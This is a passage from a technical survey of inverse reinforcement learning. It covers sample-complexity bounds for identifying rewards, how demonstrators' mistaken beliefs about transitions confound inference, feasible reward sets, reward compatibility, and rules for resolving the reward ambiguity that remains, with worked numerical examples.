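|S| √(L/(2N)) + 2(|S| + 1)L/(3N).

N is the number of next states sampled for one action in one environment, with the samples divided equally among the starting states. Consider two environments with 100 states, four actions and γ = 0.9, where the estimated second-smallest singular value is 0.1. The permitted error is 0.1/(√8 × 0.9), or about 0.039. With δ = 0.05, L is about 9.0 and the bound requires N to be about 29 million.

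That is about 291,000 samples for each state-action pair, or 233 million for all four actions in both environments. The 5 per cent risk of error applies to each environment separately, so N has to rise to about 31 million to keep the risk that either bound fails below 5 per cent. Halving the singular value would quadruple these numbers.

This is a worst-case guarantee, so the test may need less data. With n samples per pair, the squared errors in one row of a transition matrix add up to at most 1/n on average, so those in all 100 rows add up to at most 100/n. About 65,000 samples per pair, less than a quarter of the number the guarantee requires, are therefore enough to bring the typical error down to 0.039. This figure is still cautious, because the calculation treats the errors in all the rows as if they pointed in the same direction.

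The calculation also assumes a generative model, a simulator that returns a sampled next state for any state and action the observer chooses. Demonstrations don't sample all state-action pairs equally often. If the rarest pair appears on average once every ten trajectories, the observer needs about 2.9 million trajectories in each environment to see it 291,000 times.

A statistical test may need less data but gives a weaker guarantee. Chen and Fang (2018), in *Improved Inference on the Rank of a Matrix*, developed one for economists, who often need a matrix to have full rank before they can identify a model. Its null hypothesis is that the rank is at most some number r. An observer could apply it to Rolland and colleagues' matrix by deleting one column, which fixes the free constant, and testing whether the rank is at most 2|S| − 2. The test statistic is the squared smallest singular value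 of the reduced matrix, multiplied by the sample size when estimation errors shrink at the usual square-root rate. To judge whether the statistic is too large to be due to chance, the observer resamples the data many times and measures how much the estimated matrix varies.

Many earlier tests assume that the rank is at least r. Chen and Fang show that these tests can reject too often when the true rank is below r, which here would mean declaring ambiguous rewards identifiable. This matters for the investment model, whose rank falls short by 247 rather than by one. Testing each possible rank in turn avoids the false rejections, but can leave the test with little power to detect full rank. In Chen and Fang's simulations with a six-by-six matrix and 1,000 observations, this procedure almost never rejected when two or more singular values were zero or nearly zero.

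Chen and Fang's own test keeps the error rate near the chosen 5 per cent in these simulations and detects full rank more often. But its guarantee holds only as the sample grows, and the user has to choose a tuning parameter. Like the threshold on the singular value, the test can support the conclusion that the reward is identifiable but can't establish that it is ambiguous.

### Identifiable but hard to estimate

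Even with a correct certificate, the observer may not be able to estimate the reward accurately. The observer has to solve the equations using estimated choice frequencies, and a small singular value magnifies the errors in those estimates. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking that the ratio of the largest singular value to the second-smallest is not too large.

In the two-state example with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5, the second-smallest singular value is 0.33 and the ratio is about 7.5. Changing the second discount factor to 0.89 leaves the rank at 3 but lowers the singular value to 0.0075 and raises the ratio to about 360. At γ = 0.89, an agent with reward B leaves state 1 with probability 0.525, compared with 0.5 for an agent with reward A. The observer would need about 1,600 choices in state 1 for this difference to reach two standard errors, whereas a dozen would make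 it obvious at γ = 0.5. But identifiability is equally easy to certify in both cases, because the simpler condition for two discount factors uses only the differences between the actions' transition matrices.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which the opposite of the true reward nearly fits both demonstrators. The agent receives a reward of 1 in one of two states and 0 in the other. In the first environment, its actions have no effect, so it chooses each one equally often whichever state it prefers. In the second, one action in the unrewarded state raises the probability of staying there by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero. But with β = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and a temperature of 1, the agent avoids that action only 50.2 per cent of the time,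 and an agent with the opposite reward would avoid it 49.8 per cent of the time. Telling them apart takes about 50,000 choices in that state.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank test's yes-or-no answer with an angle. The undetectable reward changes in each of the two environments form a subspace of all possible rewards, and the two subspaces always share the constant rewards. The second principal angle, which is the angle between the subspaces in the next-closest direction, is above zero exactly when the rank condition holds. The closer it is to zero, the more precisely the observer must know the demonstrators' behaviour to identify the reward. The observer can calculate the angle from estimated transitions, and the error in its sine is at most proportional to the error in the transition matrices. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active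 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, go further and measure how much information each environment gives about each direction in which the reward could vary.

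## What if the transitions are not observed, or the demonstrator misjudges them?

The tests so far use the same transition probabilities for what happens after each action and for what the demonstrator expects to happen. Only the expectations affect its choices, so the probabilities in the formula for Q are the ones the demonstrator believes. Counting recorded transitions estimates the true probabilities, which differ from the believed ones if the demonstrator is mistaken about the environment.

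### Low reward or low expectations?

Suppose a forager can jump across a stream to reach berries, or stay put and get nothing. The effort of jumping reduces the reward by 3, whether or not the jump succeeds. This is the only decision, and λ = γ = 1. If the berries are worth g and the forager believes that a jump succeeds with probability p, the log-odds of jumping are pg − 3. A forager who jumps 27 per cent of the time has log-odds of −1, so pg = 2. The table shows two explanations for this behaviour, and what each predicts if a bridge makes crossing certain for the same effort.

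| Explanation | Value of berries | Believed chance of success | Jumps now | Crosses by the bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low reward | 2.5 | 0.8 | 27% | 38% |
| Low expectations | 10 | 0.2 | 27% | 99.9% |

If 80 per cent of the recorded jumps succeed, an observer who assumes that the forager knows this will infer that the berries are worth 2.5. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as a strong one. If the forager believes the chance of success is 20 per cent, the inferred value is a quarter of the true one. Recording more jumps makes the estimated success rate more precise but doesn't correct this error.

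The error can also end up in the reward for the action. An observer who knows that the berries are worth 10, but assumes rational expectations, would conclude that jumping costs 9 instead of 3. In general, putting the true probabilities T in place of the believed ones B in Cao and colleagues' theorem gives, apart from potential shaping, the reward

r(s,a) + γ Σ [B(s'|s,a) − T(s'|s,a)] V(s').

Pessimism about an action therefore looks like a dislike of it.

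Choices alone can't separate preferences from beliefs. Rawat and Rust compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent choice probabilities. With two states and two actions, a policy gives two of these probabilities, while the observer has to infer four rewards, four believed transition probabilities and the discount factor.

Beliefs can become identifiable if the observer knows the reward. If the reward is 10 for the berries and −3 for the effort, jumping 27 per cent of the time implies that the demonstrator believes the chance of getting the berries is 0.2. Rawat and Rust cite a study in which Anderson and colleagues infer what professional tennis players believe about how the direction of a serve affects the server's chance of winning. Anderson and colleagues can reasonably set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, but they also have to restrict the form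 the beliefs can take.

Some methods of inverse reinforcement learning use the recorded next states directly instead of estimating transition probabilities. This doesn't help when the demonstrator misjudges the transitions, because the recorded states come from the true transition law, not the demonstrator's beliefs. Rawat and Rust describe an application to serialised fiction, where readers decide whether to go on to the next episode based on what they expect from it. Those expectations are hard to model, and the actual next episode may not match them.

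Mistaken beliefs can also invalidate a graph test. In the environment with states A, B1 and B2 and a wait action, suppose the demonstrator wrongly believes that waiting in A leads to B1, and never learns otherwise. In the recordings, it stays in A when it waits, so the recorded graph has period 1 and passes the test. But the demonstrator expects every action in A to lead to a B state, so the graph of believed transitions has period 2 and the reward is ambiguous. An observer who knows the demonstrator's beliefs can run the graph and rank tests on the believed transitions.

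### Inferring transitions from optimal actions

If the observer has no record of where actions lead, the demonstrator's choices may still contain information about the transitions. In *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, Batra (2026) asks how much these choices could reveal in a very favourable case. The observer knows the states, actions and discount factor, can set the reward at will, and learns which actions are optimal in each state for every possible reward r(s,a).

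Even knowing the optimal actions for every reward r(s,a) doesn't determine the transition law. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the agent can choose "stay" or "switch" in each of two states. In one environment, "stay" moves the agent to the other state with probability 0.1, and "switch" does so with probability 0.8. In another, these probabilities are 0 and 0.25. The two environments have the same optimal actions for every reward.

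To see why, suppose state 2 gives 1 more reward per step than state 1, and compare switching once from state 1 with always choosing "stay". In the first environment, choosing "switch" raises the chance of reaching state 2 by 0.7, and state 2 is worth about 3.57 more than state 1, for a gain of 2.5 before discounting. In the second, "switch" raises the chance by only 0.25, but the agent then never slips back to state 1, so state 2 is worth 10 more. The gain is again 2.5, and changing the reward changes both gains equally.

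Batra proves that all such ambiguities have the same form. Two transition laws P and P' give the same optimal actions for every reward r(s,a) exactly when there is an invertible matrix L, with rows that sum to one, such that

P'(·|s,a) = [P(·|s,a) + (L_s − e_s)/γ] L⁻¹

for every state and action. Here L_s is row s of L, and e_s is a row with 1 in position s and 0 elsewhere. Multiplying the state values under P by L gives those under P'. In the example, L has rows (1.9, −0.9) and (−0.9, 1.9), which makes the difference in value between the two states 2.8 times as large.

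With n states and m actions in each state, the transition law has mn(n − 1) free numbers. If all transitions have positive probability, the optimal actions leave n(n − 1) of these undetermined, or one in m. For 100 states and four actions, that is 9,900 out of 39,600.

An entropy-regularised demonstrator doesn't help here, although it does when the observer is inferring rewards. Batra shows that the difference in total reward between any two actions is the same under both transition laws. The same algebra applies when the values include entropy bonuses, so the demonstrator would choose each action with the same probability in both environments.

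Rewards that depend on the next state remove most of the ambiguity, because the optimal action then depends on how likely each next state is. Suppose switching from state 1 gives a reward of 1 if it succeeds and −4 if it fails, and all other rewards are zero. With a success probability of 0.8, the expected reward for switching is zero, so both actions are optimal. With a probability of 0.25, it is −2.75, so the agent should stay. Batra proves that the optimal actions for all rewards of this kind determine the transition probabilities in every state with at least two actions. In a state with only one action, the transition probabilities can remain undetermined only if rewarding visits to that state never changes which actions are optimal anywhere.

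Rewards that depend only on the current state reveal less about the transitions than rewards of the form r(s,a). For example, if one of two actions is always more likely to lead to state 2, the agent may prefer it whenever state 2 has a higher reward. The observer then learns which action is more likely to lead there, but not how much more likely.

Ordinary demonstrations come from one unknown reward, or a few, and may show only one action in each state. Batra leaves open how much a finite set of known rewards would reveal. The result for all rewards r(s,a) still sets a limit, since learning the optimal actions for some rewards can't reduce the ambiguity more than learning them for all rewards.

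### Combining choices with sparse recordings

The observer often has some recorded transitions but too few to estimate the transition probabilities well. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman, Gindele and colleagues, 2016) was an early attempt to use the demonstrator's choices as additional evidence. In this method, the observer starts without knowing the reward, the true transition probabilities or what the demonstrator believes those probabilities to be. The observer then finds the combination of all three that makes the recorded choices and next states most likely. The choices depend on the reward and the believed probabilities, while the next states depend on the true probabilities.

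In their experiments, however, Herman and colleagues assume that the demonstrator's beliefs are correct. A simulated agent crosses a landscape taken from a satellite image, where moves succeed with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest. Joint estimation produced more accurate transition probabilities than counting alone, and needed fewer demonstrations to predict behaviour well. Its estimates also predicted behaviour better when transferred to a second landscape.

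This success depends on the observer having little to learn. The reward has only two unknown weights, one for the brightness of the image and one for the goal. All cells with the same terrain share the same transition probabilities, so a move in one part of the forest is evidence about every other part. The experiments don't show that joint estimation would work without such restrictions, and Herman and colleagues give no conditions under which the answer is unique.

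The more recent *Bayesian Inverse Transition Learning* (Benac, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) starts from a known reward and estimates the transition probabilities. It was motivated by hospital data, where clinicians can often say which outcomes are good but not how likely each treatment is to produce them. The method assumes that all the actions experts took in a state are equally good to within a tolerance ε, and that every other action is worse by at least ε. For example, if experts always choose treatment 1 over treatment 2 and the immediate rewards are equal, treatment 1 must lead to a better future on average. The method then finds transition probabilities that satisfy these constraints and stay close to the recorded proportions. A Bayesian version samples many sets of transition probabilities that satisfy the constraints, to show how much uncertainty remains.

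Benac and colleagues tested whether planning with the estimated probabilities leads to good decisions. In a gridworld with 25 cells, plans based on counting alone chose a near-optimal action in 37 per cent of states. The constraints raised this share to 65 per cent, and the Bayesian version raised it to 78 per cent. In ten randomly generated environments, the constraints raised the share from 43 to 76 per cent.

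The probabilities themselves improved much less, with their total distance from the true values falling by about 3 per cent in the gridworld and 8 per cent in the random environments. That fits Batra's result, since very different transition laws can lead to the same decisions. The advantage also shrank when Benac and colleagues reversed the ranking of the states' rewards in the random environments. Plans based on the constrained estimates then chose a near-optimal action in 50 per cent of states, compared with 46 per cent for counting.

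For intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, plans based on the constrained estimates matched one of the clinicians' actions in every state, while plans based on counting did so in 52 per cent of states. The constraints require this match wherever there are data, so it doesn't show that the estimated treatment effects are right. If clinicians underestimate a treatment and avoid it, the method will underestimate it too.

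Benac and colleagues also tried learning the reward together with the transitions, and the resulting plans were almost as good as those made with the true reward. But they started from a guess that placed the correct reward of 10 at the goal and zero everywhere else, and they penalised departures from it. The true reward differed from this guess only by a small penalty for each move and a larger one for crossing certain cells. The experiment shows that the method can tolerate some errors in the reward, but not how well it would work without a good initial guess.

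### When the actions are hidden

Videos often show how a situation changes without showing which actions caused the changes. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (Schur, 2026) gives the example of a television that keeps changing channel. From the video alone, nobody can tell whether an unseen viewer is using a remote control or the television is faulty.

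Observing several viewers may provide the missing evidence. If the channel changes more often for some of them, and who is watching affects the television only through the remote, the difference must come from their actions. Schur writes each demonstrator's distribution of next states as a mixture of the effects of the hidden actions, weighted by how often that demonstrator takes each one. The aim is to recover both the effects and the weights without using the reward. The weights are the demonstrators' policies, so an observer who recovers them could then infer rewards in the usual way.

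Many mixtures may fit, so Schur selects the one in which the actions' effects differ least. This gives the right answer, up to the names of the actions, if the observer knows the number of actions, their effects are linearly independent and the demonstrators' policies are diverse enough. If the transitions vary continuously over a connected space of states, a few labelled examples are enough to name the actions everywhere. In a finite environment, the observer may have to match the names separately in each state.

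The diversity condition is demanding because it implies that, for every action in every state, at least one demonstrator never takes that action. Suppose a faulty television changes channel with probability 0.9 when a viewer presses a button and 0.1 when the viewer doesn't. If one viewer always presses and another never does, the observer sees both probabilities directly. If one presses three-quarters of the time and the other a quarter, the observed rates are 0.7 and 0.3, and the method would wrongly attribute them to the two actions. Entropy-regularised demonstrators take every action some of the time, so they never satisfy the condition exactly.

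### Predicting an agent with an unknown world model

An observer who can't recover an agent's beliefs may still be able to rule out some of its future choices. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives exact limits on what can be ruled out for an agent that maximises an observed utility according to its own model of the world. The paper assumes that the agent is right about the effects of its decisions in the environment where the observer watched it, a property called grounding. The observer doesn't know what the agent believes would happen if that environment changed.

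In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. Without further intervention, 40 per cent of patients have healthy blood pressure. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. The observer wants to predict which treatment the AI will choose for new patients who have healthy blood pressure because of a second drug.

The data don't show how the other 60 per cent would respond to either treatment if a drug corrected their blood pressure. The AI may believe that a treatment would then work for all of them or for none, so it may expect a success rate anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent for treatment 1 and from 20 to 80 per cent for treatment 0. Since these ranges overlap, the observer can't rule out either choice. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that agree on everything the observer has seen but differ on which treatment is best for the new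 patients.

If 80 per cent of patients already had healthy blood pressure and the treatments worked equally well for them, the ranges would be 80 to 100 per cent for treatment 1 and 40 to 60 per cent for the other. The AI would then have to choose treatment 1, whatever else it believed. Bellot and colleagues prove that a comparison of this kind is necessary and sufficient for ruling out a decision when the change fixes some variables at given values, so no other method can rule out more decisions from the same data without further assumptions about the agent's model. These limits apply when the observer can see the utility. In inverse reinforcement learning the observer has to infer the utility too, so even fewer predictions are certain.

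## How many samples does it take to estimate the set of compatible rewards?

An observer who can't identify a single reward can still try to estimate the set of all rewards that fit the demonstrations. For a perfect demonstrator, this is the feasible reward set, which contains every reward that makes the observed policy optimal. The set is well defined whether or not the reward is identifiable.

Suppose the forager in the earlier example is a perfect demonstrator and always jumps across the stream. If a jump succeeds with probability 0.8, the berries add g to the reward and the effort subtracts c, then jumping is optimal whenever 0.8g ≥ c, and the feasible set contains all pairs (g, c) that satisfy this inequality. An observer who estimates the success rate at 0.75 will put the boundary of this set in the wrong place. Recording more jumps will correct the boundary but won't make the true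 set smaller. For example, g = 10 with c = 3 and g = 4 with c = 1 both lie inside it, and no number of recorded jumps will rule out either of them.

In an episode with a deadline, with γ = 1 and a reward that may change from step to step, a reward belongs to the feasible set exactly when it has the form

r_t(s,a) = V_t(s) − Σ T_t(s'|s,a) V_{t+1}(s') − D_t(s,a).

Here V is any function of the state and the step, provided its value is zero after the last decision. D is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and any non-negative number for the others. The observer therefore has to learn only the transition probabilities and which actions the demonstrator ever takes. How often it takes each one doesn't matter, because a perfect demonstrator takes an action only if it is optimal.

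*Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) measures the error of an estimated set with the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other. Both directions are needed because an estimate containing only the zero reward would include no incompatible rewards, since zero makes every policy optimal, but would leave out almost all the compatible ones.

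### Sampling from a simulator

*Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards* (Metelli et al., 2021) gave the first upper bound on the number of samples, assuming the observer has a generative model (a simulator). For an infinite-horizon discounted problem with S states and A actions, the bound is of order γ²SA/((1−γ)⁴ε²), up to logarithmic factors, where ε is the permitted error in the optimal Q-values. The guarantee compares each set of rewards, true and estimated, with one reference reward from the other, rather than taking the worst case over all rewards.

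The 2023 paper covers the worst case for episodes with H decisions and rewards between −1 and 1. The observer again has a simulator, and already knows the demonstrator's policy. Metelli and colleagues prove that any method that gets the whole set to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, sometimes needs a number of samples of order

H³SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S).

Sampling every action equally often in every state at every step is enough to match this, up to logarithmic factors.

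The factors S and A arise because the observer has to sample every state-action pair. One factor of H arises because the transition law may differ between steps, so the observer has to repeat this sampling at each step. The other two arise because an error in a transition probability affects the expected total of all later rewards, which can be as large as H. To get the reward to within ε, the observer therefore needs the probabilities to within about ε/H. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so this takes about H²/ε² samples of each state-action pair at each step. If the transition law is the same at every step, the observer can pool samples across steps, which reduces H³ to H².

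The two terms in brackets come from two kinds of hard problem. In one, a single unknown action slightly raises the chance of reaching a good state, and the observer has to identify that action. Reducing the risk of a mistake to δ takes a number of samples proportional to log(1/δ). In the other, each alternative action slightly raises the probabilities of some next states and lowers those of others. The number of possible patterns grows exponentially with S, and telling them apart takes a number of samples proportional to S.

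The 2021 bound lacks this extra factor of S because it concerns particular rewards. For a fixed V, the errors in the probabilities of different next states partly cancel in the sum Σ T V. But the feasible set contains rewards for many functions V, including a V that is high wherever the estimated probability is too high and low wherever it is too low, which makes the errors add up.

For H = 10, S = 20, A = 5, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 9.2 million samples, or 9,200 for each combination of state, action and step. That is a lot for a small problem with an allowed error of a quarter of the reward's range. With the constants that the formula leaves out, the guarantee for uniform sampling requires about 590 million. The proven minimum is far lower, at about 3,900 samples for H = 12 and δ = 0.03. It doesn't quite cover this example because it applies only if H is at least 12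 and δ is at most 1/32.

A rough calculation gives a figure close to the formula's. With n samples from a distribution over 20 next states, the absolute errors in the estimated probabilities add up to at most √(19/n) on average. Metelli and colleagues' bound on how transition errors affect the set requires this total to be at most 1/30 at the first step. That takes 17,100 samples per combination, or about 17 million in total if the observer samples all 1,000 combinations equally often.

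### When a small error changes the whole set

These guarantees allow the reward to depend on the state, the action and the step in any way. Many of the identifiability results above rely on restrictions, such as a reward that depends only on the state or doesn't change over time. For a perfect demonstrator, such restrictions can make the feasible set change abruptly when the estimated transitions change only slightly.

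Suppose the demonstrator chooses an action that leads to state s₊ with probability 0.501 and otherwise to s₋, while the alternative leads to each with probability one half. If the reward depends only on the state, s₊ must be worth at least as much as s₋. An observer who estimates the probability at 0.499 concludes the opposite. A reward of 1 in s₊ and −1 in s₋ belongs to the true set, but the nearest reward in the estimated set gives both states zero, an error of 1. The error is still 1 when the true probability is 0.50001 and the estimate is 0.49999. If the reward can also depend on the action, a tiny bonus for the chosen action compensates for the wrong estimate. This example follows Metelli and colleagues, who find that the error similarly jumps by at least 1/4 when the reward must stay the same at every step.

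Requiring a margin is one way to exclude such near-ties. Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume β-strict separability, which means that some state-only reward, with absolute values that add up to one, makes the demonstrator's action better than every alternative by at least β. The observer knows the optimal policy, estimates the transitions from trajectories, and wants one reward that makes this policy optimal.

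For problems with n states and two actions, Komanduru and Honorio prove a lower bound of order n log n samples, which is about 60 for 20 states, ignoring constants. They construct many environments that differ only in where the second action leads, and each needs a different reward. With too little data, no method can reliably tell the environments apart. The bound is much smaller than 9 million because the observer only has to pick one suitable reward from a finite collection, not estimate the whole feasible set to a given accuracy. Requiring a margin doesn't make the whole set easier to estimate, because Metelli and colleagues show that if the observer keeps only rewards with a given margin, a small error in the transitions can leave the estimated set empty.

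### Exploring without a simulator

An observer without a simulator has to reach a state before learning what the actions there do. Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022) study this case in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with unknown transitions and every episode starting in the same state. The observer can ask which action the demonstrator would take in each state it reaches. Their algorithm, AceIRL, tracks how uncertain the reward is for each state and action. It then plans the exploration that should reduce this uncertainty most, concentrating on policies that might still be optimal.

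For rewards between 0 and 1, AceIRL needs at most on the order of H⁵SA/ε² samples, apart from logarithmic factors. This matches the bound that Lindner and colleagues derive for uniform sampling with a simulator. In the example with H = 10, the bound comes to 40 million samples, but ε now measures how much total reward an agent would lose by following the policy that looks optimal under the estimated reward and transitions. Lindner and colleagues use this measure because some states may be almost impossible to reach, so no explorer can learn their rewards accurately.

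In experiments with AceIRL, learning by exploration took many more samples than learning with a simulator. In an environment with four paths, only one of which leads to a reward, AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to find a reasonably good policy. Random exploration needed about 17,800, while uniform sampling with a simulator needed only 1,900.

Zhao, Wang and Bai (2024) object in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* that this measure of accuracy can miss large errors. They construct pairs of problems whose distance is zero under Lindner and colleagues' measure, although their reward sets differ substantially. They also calculate that a guarantee for all rewards at once would need a factor of S² instead of S.

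Zhao and colleagues instead estimate the formula for the feasible set, which they treat as a reward mapping from each choice of V and D to a reward. The observer puts the estimated transitions and the demonstrator's observed actions into the formula. They then compare the rewards that the true and estimated mappings produce from the same V and D by measuring how much the value of a given policy differs between the two rewards.

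By exploring and questioning the demonstrator, their algorithm achieves an error of at most ε for every policy after on the order of H⁴S²A/ε² episodes. They also prove a lower bound of order H³SA·min(S,A)/ε². In the running example, the upper bound is 80 million episodes and the lower bound is 2 million, ignoring constant factors. But the upper bound holds only for ε below H⁻⁹(SA)⁻⁶, which is 10⁻²¹ in this example, so it is of little use for estimating how many episodes an observer would need for any realistic accuracy.

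### Working from logged data

In many applications the observer has only a fixed set of recordings. Suppose the forager always jumps, so the recordings never show what happens when it stays. A reward of 10 for the berries and −3 for the effort explains the jumping if staying leads to nothing. But if the berries would drift across the stream anyway, staying would be better and this reward wouldn't fit. No number of such recordings can show whether the reward belongs to the feasible set.

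In *Offline Inverse RL*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) replace the feasible set with two sets that the observer can learn. The first contains the rewards that explain the behaviour under every transition law consistent with the recordings, and the second contains those that explain it under at least one. The first is a subset of the true feasible set and the second is a superset, and they prove that no learnable subset or superset is tighter. The forager's reward is in the superset but not the subset. They require the policy to be optimal only in states the demonstrator visits, since the recordings can't show what the demonstrator would do elsewhere.

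If the recordings come only from a demonstrator who always takes the same action in each state, the subset contains only rewards that give the demonstrator's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in that state. This is because an action nobody has seen might lead to an equally good future, so the observer can never be certain that the demonstrator is giving up immediate reward for a later benefit. Lazzati and colleagues therefore assume a second dataset from a policy that also tries other actions. A recording of the forager staying and getting nothing would be enough to move its reward into the subset.

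The demonstrator's trajectories only have to include every state the demonstrator visits, so the number required depends on how rare the rarest of these states is and not on the error ε. A second set of trajectories is used to estimate transitions. It must be large enough to include the rarest combination of state, action and step that it covers, plus a number of trajectories of order H³Z/ε² · log(1/δ)(log(1/δ) + S), where Z is the number of these combinations. The error ε gives more weight to rewards for actions that appear often in the data.

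The estimated subset and superset can still be too large or too small. A more conservative algorithm, PIRLO, shrinks the estimated subset and enlarges the estimated superset, so that with high probability the true feasible set lies between them. The observer can then classify any proposed reward as compatible, incompatible or undecided. This adds a term of order H⁶/(ρε²) · log(1/δ)(log(1/δ) + S) to the number of samples needed, where ρ is how often the exploring policy takes the rarest of the demonstrator's actions. If the exploring policy visits all 100 state-action pairs of the running example equally often at each step, ρ is 0.01 and this term is 100 times as large as the one for the basic algorithm.

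Zhao and colleagues also have a method for logged data that subtracts a penalty from the estimated reward where data are sparse. The number of trajectories it needs depends on how well the data cover the states and actions that matter for the policy under evaluation. If the observer has only demonstrations and evaluates only the demonstrator's own policy, on the order of H³S²/ε² trajectories are enough, or 1.6 million in the running example. This doesn't contradict Lazzati and colleagues' negative result, because the comparison then leaves out the rewards of actions that the demonstrator never takes.

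### Grading rewards by how well they fit

All the bounds so far grow with the number of states. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) shows that this is unavoidable for the feasible set, even when the environment has a simple linear structure and the observer has a simulator. In the paper's example, the demonstrator makes a single decision in one of S states. The reward is θ for action 1 and zero for action 2, with the same θ in every state. If the demonstrator always takes action 1, θ can be anything from 0 to 1, but if it takes action 2 in even one state, θ must be zero. The observer therefore has to check every state, even though θ is the only unknown number.

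Their solution is to measure how nearly a reward explains the behaviour, by subtracting the total the demonstrator earns under that reward from the best total any policy could earn. The feasible set consists of the rewards for which this gap is zero. If there are a million equally likely states and one is an exception, θ = 1 has a gap of one millionth. An observer who accepts a gap that small doesn't need to find the exception.

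The task is then to test proposed rewards. The observer averages the reward along the demonstrated trajectories, explores the environment to estimate the best possible total, and accepts the reward if the difference is below a threshold. When the transitions and reward are linear in d known features, the observer needs on the order of H³d/ε² · log(1/δ) demonstrations and H⁵d/ε² · (d + log(1/δ)) exploration episodes. Neither count depends on the number of states. Without this linear structure, exploring still takes on the order of H³SA/ε² · (S + log(1/δ)) episodes if the observer wants to be able to test any reward.

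Testing whether a single reward is compatible takes few demonstrations. For rewards between 0 and 1 and episodes with ten decisions, about 3,500 trajectories are enough to estimate the demonstrator's average total reward to within 0.25 with 97.5 per cent confidence, regardless of the number of states. The same approach works for an imperfect demonstrator if the observer knows bounds on how far the demonstrator's average total reward falls below the best possible.

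But a small gap can be misleading. In an example from Lazzati and colleagues, an agent choosing between muffin, cake and soup eats the muffin. The table shows two rewards from their example and a third that is the second divided by 100.

| Reward | Muffin | Cake | Soup | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly right | 0.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong, but scaled down | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 |

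The gap correctly separates the first two rewards, although both are outside the feasible set. But it does not separate the first from the third, even though the third ranks the muffin no higher than the soup. A threshold is therefore meaningful only if the observer fixes the scale of the rewards beforehand.

Logged data cause the same difficulty as before, because the best possible total may depend on actions that nobody recorded. Lazzati and colleagues therefore calculate the smallest and largest gaps consistent with the data. In the forager example, the recordings never show the forager staying. Jumping earns 5 on average and staying might earn anything from 0 to 10, so the gap could be anywhere from 0 to 5.

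### Demonstrators who sometimes err

If the demonstrator is entropy-regularised, the observer has to estimate how often the demonstrator takes each action, because the reward formula contains λ log π(a|s). At λ = 1, estimating this term with a standard error of 0.1 requires about 100 visits to the state for an action with probability 0.5, and about 9,900 for an action with probability 0.01. But the compatible rewards differ only by potential shaping, so the observer can describe the whole set by estimating one of them.

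Belomestny and colleagues proved finite-sample bounds of this kind in December 2025. They select their canonical reward by a least-squares criterion and bound its error using the error in a penalised maximum-likelihood estimate of the policy. In the two-state example where the agent always chooses each action with equal probability, the compatible reward with the smallest sum of squares is zero everywhere, so the estimate will approach zero as data accumulate, even if the agent's true reward is B, which gives −9.693 for one action.

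The 1/n rate that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour proved in May 2026 is faster than the 1/√n rate that more general arguments often give. Reducing the squared error to a hundredth takes 100 times as many demonstrations at the 1/n rate, compared with 10,000 times as many at 1/√n. But their guarantee weights error by the curvature of the loss, so reaching a given unweighted accuracy can take many more demonstrations. If the loss curves 10,000 times less in one direction than in another, reaching the same unweighted accuracy in the flatter direction can take 10,000 times as many.

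Both approaches also require the transition law to convert a policy into a reward or a reward into a policy, so having to estimate it adds another source of error. If the values of two next states differ by 10 and γ = 0.9, an error of 0.01 in the probability of reaching one instead of the other changes the inferred reward by 0.09, even if the observer knows the policy exactly.

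## What do methods do with the ambiguity that remains?

Most applications need one reward rather than a set. A method that returns one has to choose among all the rewards that explain the behaviour, and forecasts can depend heavily on the rule it uses.

The table shows the rewards that four rules select for an agent in the two-state environment with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The agent switches from state 1 with probability 0.8 and from state 2 with probability 0.2. The last column gives the probability that the agent still chooses "switch" in state 1 after a change that makes both actions there lead back to state 1.

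| Rule | State 1: stay, switch | State 2: stay, switch | Forecast for "switch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay" has zero reward | 0, 13.86 | 0, −13.86 | 99.9999% |
| "Switch" has zero reward | −0.73, 0 | 0.73, 0 | 67% |
| Reward depends only on the state | 0, 0 | 1.54, 1.54 | 50% |
| Reward is log π(a\|s) | −1.61, −0.22 | −0.22, −1.61 | 80% |

All four rewards reproduce the original behaviour exactly, so more demonstrations would not help to choose between them.

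### Fixing the reward of one action

Economists usually pick a reference action b and set its reward to zero in every state. With that reward fixed, the policy formula becomes

V(s) = −λ log π(b|s) + γ Σ T(s'|s,b) V(s'),

which has exactly one solution, and V then gives the rewards of all the other actions. In the bus-engine problem the reference action is replacing the engine, and Kang notes that its payoff is part of the model's specification, so nobody estimates it from the data. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a more general version, which fixes the average reward in each state under some chosen policy. Making the rewards in each state sum to zero is a special case.

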